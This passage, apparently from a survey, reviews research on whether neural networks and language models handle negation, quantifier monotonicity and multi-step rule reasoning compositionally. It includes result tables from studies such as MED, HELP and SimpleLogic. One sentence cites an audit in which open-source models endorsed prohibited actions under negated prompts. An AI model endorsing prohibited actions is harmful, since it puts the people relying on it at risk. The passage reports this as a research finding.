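Langedijk and colleagues then made seven new training sets, each without one combination of symbols. For four of them, they rewrote the formulas that contained the combination as logically equivalent ones. For instance, "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B" by De Morgan's laws. A rewritten formula has the same solutions, so these training sets kept their size and answers and lost only the excluded combination. For the other three sets, they deleted the formulas that contained the combination.

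| Combination missing from training | Formulas affected | How they removed it | Did networks handle it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" applied to "and" | 41% | rewrote as "not A or not B" | Mostly no |
| "not" applied to "or" | 41% | rewrote as "not A and not B" | No |
| "not" applied to "exclusive or" | 25% | rewrote as "A if and only if B" | Mostly no |
| "not" applied to the variable b | 47% | deleted | Yes |
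| "and" with "not" on its left side | 52% | moved the "not" to the right, or rewrote as "not (A or B)" | Yes |
| "and" applied to "exclusive or" | 26% | deleted | Yes, except the graph network |
| "if and only if" applied to "not" | 49% | deleted | Yes |

In four of the seven cases, the transformers did about as well on the missing combination as transformers trained on the full training set. They successfully combined familiar symbols in new ways, even though between a quarter and half of the formulas had been removed from three of these four training sets. The graph network was weaker on "and" applied to "exclusive or", scoring 76%.

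All three clear failures involve "not" applied to another operator. A shortage of data can't explain them, because the training set kept its full size in these cases. The networks could also still handle the individual operators. A network trained without "not (A or B)" was as accurate as before on formulas without that combination, including those with "or" elsewhere.

The test also nearly meets the standard of fairness that Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues proposed, because the training data show what "not" and "or" each do. It falls short because the networks get only final answers, not truth values for the parts of a formula. The training data also don't rule out treating "not or" as an idiom with its own meaning, but a learner that did so would not be combining the meanings of "not" and "or", which is the ability in question.

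### Why "not (a or b)" was too hard

Random formulas are a poor way to examine such failures, because a network can often satisfy an "or" formula while ignoring half of it. Langedijk and colleagues therefore used templates to write 8,301 short formulas in which the combination of operators being tested usually affects the answer. Networks trained on the full data solved at least 97.5% of them, whereas choosing partial assignments at random would solve 26%.

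The simplest of these formulas is "not (a or b)", which is true only when a and b are both false. No architecture could solve it when the training data had no formulas that apply "not" to "or". The transformer with tree positions output "a true, b false". For the same formula with the letters e and c, the graph network output "c true" and the LSTM output "e false". The LSTM's output is right about e but leaves c open, and the formula is false if c is true.

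The 26% guessing rate is an average over all the short formulas, and it hides large differences between them. We can count how many of the 242 possible answers satisfy each of the simplest ones:

| Formula | What makes it true | Answers that satisfy it | Networks that solved an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| not (a or b) | both are false | 27 (11%) | none |
| not (a exclusive-or b) | both have the same value | 54 (22%) | graph network, LSTM |
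| not (a and b) | at least one is false | 135 (56%) | transformer with tree positions, graph network, LSTM |

The formulas that more networks solved are also easier to solve by guessing. More than half of all possible answers to "not (a and b)" are correct, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a network processed the "not".

Many of the wrong answers would have been right without the "not". For example, "a true, b false" satisfies both "a or b" and "a exclusive-or b", but not the negation of either. To test this more widely, Langedijk and colleagues deleted the "not" from each formula and checked whether the network's answer changed. The answer stayed the same most often for transformers with numbered positions, and least often for the graph network and LSTM. They conclude that the transformers had not formed one general operation for negation and had to learn it separately for each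 operator. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell had found something similar with quantifiers, in that the effect of a logical word depended on the words around it.

One likely reason the same networks could apply "not" to a new variable is that all variables behave alike. A network that has learned to make "not a" true by setting a to false can do the same with b. Operators differ, since "not (a and b)" is true when at least one variable is false, while "not (a or b)" is true only when both are. A network that only had to work out whether a formula is true for given values of its variables could compute the value of "a or b" and reverse it, and the same method would work for any operator. A network that has to produce the values can't simply reverse its answer at the end. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from this task and not from negation in general.

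### Can small networks stand in for large ones?

The largest of these networks has about 1.8 million parameters, and all of them trained only on formulas. Their failure shows that a network can score 94% on a random split without having a general operation for "not". It doesn't establish whether language models with billions of parameters have the same weakness.

One reason for doubt is that the small networks saw very little variety in training. When "not or" was left out, they saw "not" applied only to variables and three other operators. In a language model's training text, "not" applies to an enormous range of phrases, and such variety can matter more than the amount of data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models did not learn to handle new combinations of features when given more data of the same kind, but did improve when the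 training data contained more combinations. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo found much the same with sentences.

Because retraining a large model seven times would cost too much, Langedijk and colleagues suggest using small networks as surrogates. Researchers would train several small networks on a task, compare their internal workings with those of a large model on the same task, and pick the closest match. They could then hold out patterns from the small network's training and use the results to predict how the large model generalises. Langedijk and colleagues haven't tried this yet.

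Some evidence suggests that results from small models can predict results from large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten sets of text. The sets that gave a 57-million-parameter model lower errors generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model. A 40-million-parameter model matched the largest one poorly on two of the six tests. Even that model is more than twenty times the size of Langedijk and colleagues' transformers, and the study compared average error, not success on a missing pattern.

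Experiments on small networks alone cannot settle whether larger networks can combine operators in new ways. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers must run some experiments on larger models to establish whether a result carries over to them. Even if two networks had similar activations on familiar formulas, they could still respond differently to an unfamiliar one.

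In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 60 to 75 million parameters on problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" The transformers had trouble when the test used several variable names that never occurred in training. Lazić and colleagues traced part of this to the vectors for the unused names. Training pushed these vectors in much the same direction until they were nearly identical, so the network could hardly tell one new variable from another. The researchers then looked at Gemma 3, a family of language models with 99 deliberately unused symbols, and found that the vectors for those symbols had also become alike. This shows that the same process occurs in a much larger model, though not that Gemma 3 reasons badly.

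Nobody has yet done the same for negation. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two language models ten examples each of how to find the words that a "not" applies to in an English sentence. Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, was right 76% of the time when asked to copy out the words, 33% when asked for only the last one, and never when asked to mark every word with a 0 or a 1. The sentences were the same each time, so most of these differences must come from the form of the answer. The scores therefore don't show whether the model lacks a general operation for "not".

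A closer equivalent of the small-network test would be to define a new operator in the prompt, show the model examples that use it without "not", and then ask for an assignment that satisfies a formula in which the operator is negated. That combination could not have appeared in the training data, and the test would not require retraining the model.

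## Do language models know which inferences a quantifier allows?

The networks that failed on "not (a or b)" were trained only on formulas, whereas language models learn "not" from ordinary text, along with "no", "few" and "most". Researchers have tested these words mainly through monotonicity, which is the direction, toward more general or more specific terms, in which one can replace a term and keep the sentence true. Most of the models they tested date from 2018 to 2023 and are much weaker than today's, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The tests are still worth knowing because they show how a network can get one direction right without using the quantifier.

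### Why "no", "few" and "not" reverse the direction

"No dogs bark" is true if the set of dogs and the set of barking things don't overlap. Replacing "dogs" with "puppies" can't add members to the overlap, so the sentence stays true, while replacing it with "animals" might add some. "Few" and "at most three" put an upper limit on the overlap, so making the overlap smaller can't make the sentence false. "Some" and "at least three" set a lower limit, so a true sentence stays true when a term is replaced with a more general one.

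"Not" reverses the direction of entailment between statements. If A entails B, then A must be false whenever B is false, so "not B" entails "not A". For example, "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", so "Rex is not an animal" entails "Rex is not a dog".

Two reversals cancel out. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, give the example "When every young person bought a ticket, that shop was open". Here "when" reverses the direction of everything in its clause, including the part that "every" has already reversed:

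| Phrase | Direction after "every" | Direction after "when" as well | Safe replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| young person | downward | upward | person |
| ticket | upward | downward | movie ticket |

The sentence therefore entails "When every person bought a movie ticket, that shop was open". Whenever every person bought a movie ticket, every young person bought one too, so the shop was open.

"Few" is harder to classify than the others because it can mean "a small number" or "a small proportion". If it means "a small number", it is downward in both positions, which is how Yanaka and colleagues classify it. If it means "a small proportion", only the second position is downward. The first isn't, because "few people play the violin" is true and "few violinists play the violin" is false.

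### Stress tests for networks trained on everyday sentences

In 2018, most networks for natural language inference learned from SNLI or MultiNLI, two large collections in which crowd workers had written hypotheses for given premises. Good networks scored over 70% on MultiNLI, where random guessing would get about 33%. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues examined a sample of one leading network's errors. In 29% of them, the network seemed to have relied on how many words the premise and hypothesis shared. In another 13%, a word like "no" or "not" had led it to answer "contradiction".

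Naik and colleagues then wrote programs that generate stress tests, each of which isolates one difficulty:

- **Antonyms:** one word changes to its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The label is always contradiction.
- **Numbers:** if Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds.
- **Word overlap:** the hypothesis gains the words "and true is true".
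- **Negation:** the hypothesis gains the words "and false is not true".
- **Length:** the premise gains "and true is true" five times.
- **Spelling:** one word contains a typing error.

They ran the tests on four leading networks and two simple baselines, all of which turn each sentence into a vector separately:

| Network | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
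|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7% | 11.6% | 30.3% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| Balazs and colleagues | 71.3% | 36.4% | 30.2% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| Conneau and colleagues | 70.3% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Simple LSTM | 70.2% | 13.2% | 31.3% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
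| Sum of word vectors | 63.5% | 6.3% | 30.3% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |

On antonyms, five of the six networks scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, because they were using word overlap as a sign of entailment. The sentences in each pair differ in only one word, so this cue gives the wrong answer, and on average 86% of the errors were false answers of "entailment". Some of the labels are doubtful, since at least two of three annotators agreed on "contradiction" for only 86% of a sample, but that can't explain scores like 15%.

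The negation test is less informative about negation than its name suggests. Adding "false is not true" lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, but adding "and true is true", which contains no "not", lowered it by about 17. The networks also answered "neutral" more often, rather than "contradiction" as expected, apparently because the extra words reduced the overlap between the sentences. And since "false is not true" doesn't change what the rest of the sentence means, a network could pass by ignoring the phrase, without knowing what "not" does.

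Naik and colleagues also retrained the simple LSTM with "and false is not true" added to copies of its training examples, which raised its score on the negation test to 68.9%. When they changed the added phrase to "green is not red", the score fell to 49.0%, because the network had learned to ignore only the first phrase.

### The Monotonicity Entailment Dataset

To test whether a network has learned how "no" or "few" affects inference, researchers need sentence pairs in which whether one sentence follows from the other depends on that word. Yanaka and colleagues collected 5,382 such pairs in the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). They took 1,314 from linguistics publications and older test suites, and got the rest with the help of crowd workers.

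For these, a program parsed an ordinary sentence and marked the direction of each phrase. Workers saw the sentence with one phrase underlined and replaced that phrase with something more specific, for example changing "Tom hardly ever listens to music" to "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll". The workers needed no knowledge of logic, because the direction of the phrase determined the label. The new sentence followed from the old one if the direction was downward, but not if it was upward. Three other workers then judged each pair, and Yanaka and colleagues kept only the pairs where all three agreed with the computed label. They also swapped the two sentences in some pairs and reversed the label, to make the two labels more equal in number.

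They tested five kinds of network, including BERT, a transformer already trained to predict missing words in Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

| Network and training data | Upward | Downward | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 65.5% | 63.3% | 50.4% |
| BiMPM, SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% | 54.6% |
| ESIM, SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% | 53.8% |
| Decomposable attention, SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% | 51.4% |
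| KIM, SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% | 48.0% |
| BERT, SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 44.7% |

No network reached 55% overall, and none did better on downward pairs than always guessing the most common label. KIM, which has access to a database of relations between words, did worse on those pairs than most of the other networks, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't seem to be the cause of the low scores.

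BERT's 22.8% on downward pairs is again well below chance. According to *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), models trained on data like MultiNLI tend to treat every position as upward. Results on MoNLI, a 2020 data set about negation, pointed to the same tendency. However, results on MED's pairs with "and" and "or" suggest that BERT had learned something even simpler.

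Adding "or danced" to "every man sang" makes the claim more general, so the longer sentence follows from the shorter one. A network that treated every position as upward and interpreted "or" correctly would get this right. BERT was right on only 4.2% of upward pairs with "or". On downward pairs with "or", where the shorter sentence follows from the longer one, it scored 80.4%. With "and", it scored 94.3% on upward pairs and 24.5% on downward pairs. All four scores fit a rule that doesn't involve quantifiers, which is that a sentence entails whatever remains when some of its words are deleted. That rule works well for most everyday pairs.

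BERT's treatment of "few" supports the same conclusion. All the networks failed on 394 of the pairs, and 148 of these were downward pairs with "few". Yanaka and colleagues changed "few" to "a few", which reverses the direction of inference, and then tried deleting "few". BERT gave the same answers each time.

### Why training on one direction harmed the other

One possible reason for these failures is that the training data contained almost no downward inferences. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 in the whole MultiNLI training set. *HELP* (2019) supplied many more. It is an automatically generated set of about 36,000 pairs, with 21,192 downward pairs and 7,784 upward ones. Its makers illustrate downward inference with a pair from the older FraCaS suite: if at most ten commissioners spend time at home, then at most ten female commissioners do. Adding HELP to MultiNLI changed BERT's scores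 on MED as follows:

| Pairs | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|
| All downward pairs | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| All upward pairs | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| Downward pairs with "or" | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Upward pairs with two reversals | 74.2% | 28.7% |

BERT seems to have improved on downward pairs by learning that the more specific sentence follows when a word like "no" or "when" is present. The evidence is in the last row, where every pair has a phrase under two downward words, as in the example with "when" and "every", so the direction is upward again. BERT lost 45 points on these pairs, but a network that had learned to work out directions should have gained on them, or at least not lost that much. Its earlier score of 74.2% probably didn't show that it could work out directions either, because the deletion rule happens to give the right answer on many of these pairs.

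Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on one direction at a time, using between 50 and 5,000 examples from HELP. With more upward examples, it did better on upward pairs and worse on downward ones. More downward examples had the opposite effect. We should expect this from almost any learner. If every training pair is upward, the rule "the more general sentence follows" is always right, so the quantifier carries no information and further training strengthens the rule.

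Their experiment with mixed training sets is more informative. They kept the total at 5,000 examples and varied the proportions of upward and downward pairs. Once downward pairs made up more than half, BERT did better on them than on upward pairs. A network that used the quantifier to choose the direction of inference would not depend so much on which direction was more common, at least while it still had plenty of examples of both.

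### Where the phrase stands in the sentence

MED can't show which combinations were in a network's training data, so Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, generated their own sentences and controlled the training data. They used four upward quantifiers ("some", "a few", "at least three", "more than three"), four downward ones ("no", "few", "at most three", "less than three"), and seven ways of making a phrase more specific or more general.

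The smallest training set combined one quantifier with all seven kinds of replacement, and all eight quantifiers with one kind. For example, it could include the inferences from "some small dogs ran" to "some dogs ran" and from "no animals ran" to "no dogs ran". The test would then include the inference from "no dogs ran" to "no small dogs ran". The correct answer can be worked out from the training examples, since the first shows that small dogs are a kind of dog and the second shows that "no" is downward.

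BERT scored about 75% on the unseen combinations, while an LSTM and a tree-shaped LSTM stayed near 50%, which is chance. Yanaka and colleagues then added all seven replacements for one more upward and one more downward quantifier, and BERT scored 100% on the remaining quantifiers. It had evidently sorted the quantifiers into two groups and applied what it had learned from one member of each group to the rest. This global generalisation is a much stronger result than a high score on a random split.

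But the success depended on the position of the phrase. Accuracy fell for all three networks when the sentences began with an adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", even though "slowly" doesn't affect which inferences "several" allows. It fell further as the sentences became less like those in training, for instance with "Near the shore" at the front or with the replaced phrase in the object ("Some tiger touched several small dogs"). Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the networks tended to estimate the label from the beginning of the two sentences. BERT's earlier training on books and Wikipedia had included adverbs in every position, so unfamiliarity with such sentences doesn't easily explain its errors.

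The researchers also put one quantifier inside the scope of another, as in "Several animals that chased several dogs ran". BERT scored slightly above chance on such sentences when the combination of quantifiers was unseen, and the other two scored no better than chance. Training on more combinations didn't help.

Another test varied the depth of the sentences. A sentence of depth 1 has no embedded clause, and each further level adds one inside the last:

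| Depths in training | Depth in the test | BERT | LSTM | Tree LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 75.2% | 75.4% | 86.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 49.9% | 45.8% | 48.4% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 77.9% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 53.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |

The networks generalised partly to sentences one level deeper than any in training, but scored close to chance on sentences two levels deeper. BERT's scores on sentences one level deeper varied by about ten points between training runs, so even this partial success was unreliable.

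People might not do much better. One sentence of depth 4 contains the phrase "several rabbits that loved several foxes more than three monkeys cleaned", and most readers would need to write it down to work out who did what. Yanaka and colleagues report no human scores for these sentences. A network could handle each quantifier correctly and still misparse the clauses, as a person would.

That defence doesn't cover the test in the other direction. Networks trained only on sentences of depth 3 scored 100% on new sentences of that depth, but about 50% on sentences of depth 1 and 2. BERT could label pairs about animals that chased cats that followed dogs, but did no better than chance on pairs like "some dogs ran" and "some animals ran". Someone who can follow the long sentence can also follow the short one, so the networks must have labelled the long sentences in some other way, probably by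 matching whole patterns like those in their training data.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

Negative quantifiers are hard for people too, and human annotators often disagree about downward inferences. If people get these inferences wrong, a network's errors on them might be only weak evidence that it doesn't know which ones a quantifier allows.

The three workers who checked each of MED's 15,339 candidate pairs often disagreed with the computed label. All three agreed with it for only about 22% of pairs, and none did for about 24%. This doesn't show that people find downward inferences harder, since by the published counts, individual judgments matched the label about 55% of the time on downward pairs and 42% on upward ones. These rates aren't directly comparable either, because at this stage every downward pair was labeled "entailment" and every upward pair had the other label. Workers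 could also answer that a pair was unnatural, which counted as a mismatch, so many mismatches may have come from awkward sentences and some from inferences that are valid but odd. For example, few people would infer "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes" from "I saw a dog", though it follows.

Human error can't explain BERT's scores on the final data set, since nearly all the disputed pairs are gone from the crowdsourced part. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 21.2% on the downward pairs that remain in that part.

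We can't take a human score from MED's own figures, because Yanaka and colleagues selected the pairs for agreement. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked new annotators to label samples of 100 pairs. The majority vote of three people was right on 89% of the entailments and 94% of the non-entailments. The samples mixed upward and downward pairs, so they don't give a separate human score for each direction.

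### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Basmov and colleagues gave the same kind of pairs to language models of 2023. They showed the models two texts and asked whether the second was true, false or neutral given the first. They included no worked examples because they wanted to know what the models had learned from their general training.

They counted "false" as an error on pairs that aren't entailments, since the right answer was "neutral". Yanaka and colleagues had accepted either label for such pairs. The last column applies this more lenient rule to Basmov and colleagues' results:

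| | Entailments | Other pairs, "neutral" only | Other pairs, "neutral" or "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 28% | 78% |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 43% | 42% | 63% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 36% | 35% | 54% |

The lenient rule raises GPT-3.5's score from below chance to roughly chance. It averaged about 52% over the two kinds of pair because it rejected most pairs of both kinds. GPT-4 averaged about 69%, clearly above chance but clearly below the human score of 92%.

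GPT-4 also didn't tend to get downward pairs wrong, as BERT did. About three-quarters of the entailments in MED are downward, so a random sample of 100 entailments would contain about 76 downward ones. Even if GPT-4 accepted all the upward ones, it must have accepted roughly 46 of the downward ones to reach 70%. Still, an earlier version of GPT-4 tended to answer "neutral" and scored 88% on the pairs that aren't entailments, while the June version tended to answer "entailment". Such a shift in the overall balance of answers has little to do with knowledge of individual quantifiers.

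Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step made it answer "neutral" more often, whether or not that was right. Basmov and colleagues read a sample of its explanations, covering several types of inference, and found that half of the correct answers in the sample came with an incorrect explanation.

### "Most", "few" and "at least three"

Most of these tests check which replacements a quantifier allows. Madusanka, Zahid and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether models had learned what quantifiers mean, in *Not all quantifiers are equal*. They described small invented worlds, listing for example who is a musician and who is a guitarist, and had the model decide whether a sentence such as "At least 3 musicians are guitarists" was true in that world. They chose this task because earlier work, such as *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (2022), had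 used inferences that also depend on common sense.

They trained Flan-T5, a language model from Google, on 8,000 examples for each of nine quantifiers. They also tested models without this training, on easier worlds with three to six people. Guessing would score 50%.

| Quantifier | Flan-T5 (0.8 billion parameters), trained | Flan-T5 (11 billion), untrained | ChatGPT, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
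| at least K | 94.2% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| less than K | 95.1% | 63.0% | 48.5% |
| more than K | 94.9% | 86.5% | 82.6% |
| at most K | 96.6% | 50.6% | 42.9% |
| exactly K | 90.8% | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| some | 92.2% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| all | 91.4% | 59.5% | 57.8% |
| most | 90.4% | 65.7% | 54.6% |
| few | 91.1% | 57.6% | 44.4% |

After training, the models scored about equally well on downward and upward quantifiers. Their scores fell only slightly when Madusanka and colleagues tested them on larger numbers than any in the training data. This is good evidence that the models had learned something general about "at least" and "at most", since they could not have memorized answers for those numbers.

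The untrained models' results are harder to explain. "At most three musicians are guitarists" is true exactly when "more than three musicians are guitarists" is false, so a model that can judge one sentence can judge the other by reversing its answer. Yet ChatGPT scored 82.6% with "more than" and 42.9% with "at most". Madusanka and colleagues found that the models answered "false" too often with "at most" and "less than". They suggest that this comes partly from knowledge of the real world, where far more than three musicians are guitarists. If so, the models may have interpreted "at most" correctly but applied it to musicians in general instead of only those in the story. This would also explain the low scores on "all", because very few sentences like "all artists are engineers" are true in reality.

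The figures for "most" need some caution. In the published definition, "most artists are engineers" is true when the number of artists who are engineers is more than half the number who aren't. With ten artists, four engineers would be enough, because four is more than half of six. If the program that labelled the data used this definition, "most" meant "more than a third", and an untrained model would be marked wrong for using the word correctly.

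Some work on "few" looks at which words models predict instead of asking them questions. For instance, "fly" should be less likely after "few birds can" than after "most birds can". *Rarely a problem?* (2023) tested 22 language models on 960 sentences of roughly this kind. All did poorly after words like "few", and larger models generally did worse. In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023), accuracy on two similar tests was between 50% and 60%.

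These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because they depend on the assumption that a model's knowledge of "few" shows up in how it ranks the next word. A model could give "fly" a high probability after "few birds can" because "birds" and "fly" often occur together, and still correctly classify the finished sentence as false. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* acknowledges this assumption, but also concludes that quantifiers may matter less for understanding language than researchers had thought, since models keep improving on other benchmarks without mastering quantifiers. Another explanation is that those benchmarks, such as MultiNLI, contain few examples in which the quantifier decides the answer.

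### Models of 2025 and 2026

Neural networks have no general difficulty with downward meanings. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained networks to judge whether an unfamiliar quantifier was true of a situation. The networks learned both "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which is neither upward nor downward. In a larger comparison from 2025, quantifiers closer to being monotone were also easier for both LSTMs and transformers to learn. This makes it more likely that BERT's trouble with downward pairs came from having few such pairs in its training data.

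Current models can draw some downward inferences. If no reptiles have fur and all snakes are reptiles, then no snakes have fur. This syllogism makes a downward replacement, of "reptiles" with "snakes" after "no". Its form is one of the 15 that are valid in modern logic, and GPT-5 accepted all 15 in tests by Zang and colleagues. The test is easier than MED because the premises state that snakes are reptiles and no phrase is under two reversals. But a model that treated every position as upward would have failed it. MED and HELP are of limited use for testing current models because both have been public since 2019. *GLoRE* (2023), a collection of reasoning tests for language models, uses HELP's training set as test material.

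The evidence on negation is less encouraging, but it also bears less directly on logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews earlier work in which larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones unless they had been trained to follow instructions. It also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. A model that endorses a prohibited action may have misread the "not", or it may have read it correctly and answered badly for other reasons.

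Recent models differ from people in an unexpected way with "most". In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people and five models images of 100 black squares and white circles. They asked them to complete "___ objects are squares" with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", and to estimate the proportion of squares. The two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, estimated the proportions better than GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. The o4-mini model also put the four quantifiers in the same order as people generally did, while GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many".

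When people chose "most", the proportion of squares they reported most often was between 91% and 100%. For o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, the most typical range was between 51% and 70%, depending on the language. Montero and colleagues rightly count this as a difference between the models and human speakers, but both patterns are compatible with the logician's definition of "most", which requires only that the proportion be more than half.

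## Do transformers that score well on stated rules follow the rules?

To pass the tests of "no", "few" and "most", a model had to have learned the meanings of those words beforehand. Another group of tests puts everything the model needs into the input. The model reads some facts and some if-then rules in English, then decides whether a further statement follows from them. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, give an example that shortens to this:

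- **Facts:** Bob is big. Bob is round. Dave is green. Dave is rough.
- **Rules:** Big people are rough. All rough people are green. If someone is young and round then they are kind.

"Bob is green" follows in two steps, because Bob is big and therefore rough, and rough people are green. A statement's depth is the number of steps in its shortest proof. "Bob is kind" doesn't follow, because nothing establishes that Bob is young. In this task, any statement that the facts and rules don't prove counts as false, so the correct answer is "false" rather than "unknown". This convention has odd results. Given only the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", the correct conclusion is that the car isn't working, because nothing proves that it has gas.

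The facts and rules change from problem to problem, so knowledge of the world is little help. Clark and colleagues give the example of iron nails, which conduct electricity if the rules are that iron is a metal and that metals conduct. When the rules made iron an insulator instead, their network changed its answer to match.

### From three-step proofs to five-step proofs

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer of the same design as BERT, on about 70,000 computer-generated questions at a time. Each training set had a different limit on depth. On new problems within that limit, the network always scored at least 99%. They then tested it on deeper problems:

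| Deepest proofs in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99.0% | 36.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 steps | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 steps | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 steps | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

Many of these scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because a network trained on short proofs answers "false" whenever the proof is longer than it can handle, and most statements that need longer proofs are true. The impressive result is in the third row, where a network trained on proofs of up to three steps was right on 97.6% of statements that need five. It therefore could not have been matching whole proofs to stored ones.

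Clark and colleagues also deleted sentences from the problems. If a sentence occurs in every proof of a statement, deleting it should change the answer from "true" to "false". The network scored 99.4% on the original problems but made this change 81% of the time. In the other cases, it still accepted a statement that no longer followed, so its "true" answers didn't always depend on the whole proof. This weakness probably has little effect on ordinary test scores because few test problems are exactly one sentence short of a proof.

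Training on deeper proofs didn't always help. On a hand-written set of rules about electrical circuits, the network trained on five-step proofs scored 76.7%, while the one trained on one-step proofs scored 97.5%. Nearly all the errors involved a kind of statement that was very rare in the training data. Clark and colleagues claim only that the network reproduces the answers of a formal reasoner, and they leave open whether it is reasoning.

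### BERT has room for the right procedure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied that open question using a simpler class of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem describes one person, Alice, using between 5 and 30 adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions and a single conclusion, and doesn't use "not" or "or". Deciding whether a given statement, called the query, is true takes at most six steps.

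A short procedure called forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts with a list of the given facts, finds every rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds their conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose Alice is happy and clever, and the rules are "if happy, kind", "if happy and clever, calm", "if kind and calm, patient" and "if sad, tired". The first round adds "kind" and "calm", and the second adds "patient". "Tired" never gets onto the list, so the query "Alice is tired" is false.

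Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can carry out this procedure. They found parameter values with which the first layer puts the text into a usable form and the later layers each perform one round of forward chaining. The last layer also checks whether the query is on the list. With these values, a BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem of up to n − 2 steps, which is ten steps for the standard 12-layer version. They built this network, and it solved every problem of that depth correctly.

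This result is about capacity, meaning what a network could compute with suitable parameters. Training may not find those parameters, because another setting may make almost as few errors on the training examples. We therefore can't predict from the proof what a trained BERT will do. But if a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, the proof shows that the reason can't be that the network is too small or has the wrong design.

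### The same problems, generated in two ways

To train BERT, Zhang and colleagues needed random examples. Choosing evenly from all possible problems would not work, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- **Rules first:** choose how many adjectives, facts and rules to have, pick them at random, and then compute whether the query follows.
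- **Labels first:** mark each adjective true or false at random, and then pick facts and rules that agree with the marks.

Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and the correct procedure for solving a problem is the same for both. For each method, Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 problems at every depth from zero to six. They trained one BERT on each method's problems and a third on both. For the last test below, they changed the labels-first method slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs.

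| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
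| Both | Labels first, more proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Each BERT network did very well on new problems from the source it was trained on and much worse on problems from another source. Forward chaining works equally well on problems from every source, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong for the network trained on rules-first problems. It scored over 99% on labels-first problems of up to two steps, as we would expect if it had learned to chain a couple of rules but used a less reliable method for longer proofs. That explanation doesn't fit the network trained on labels-first problems, which scored only 66.9% on rules-first problems that need a single step.

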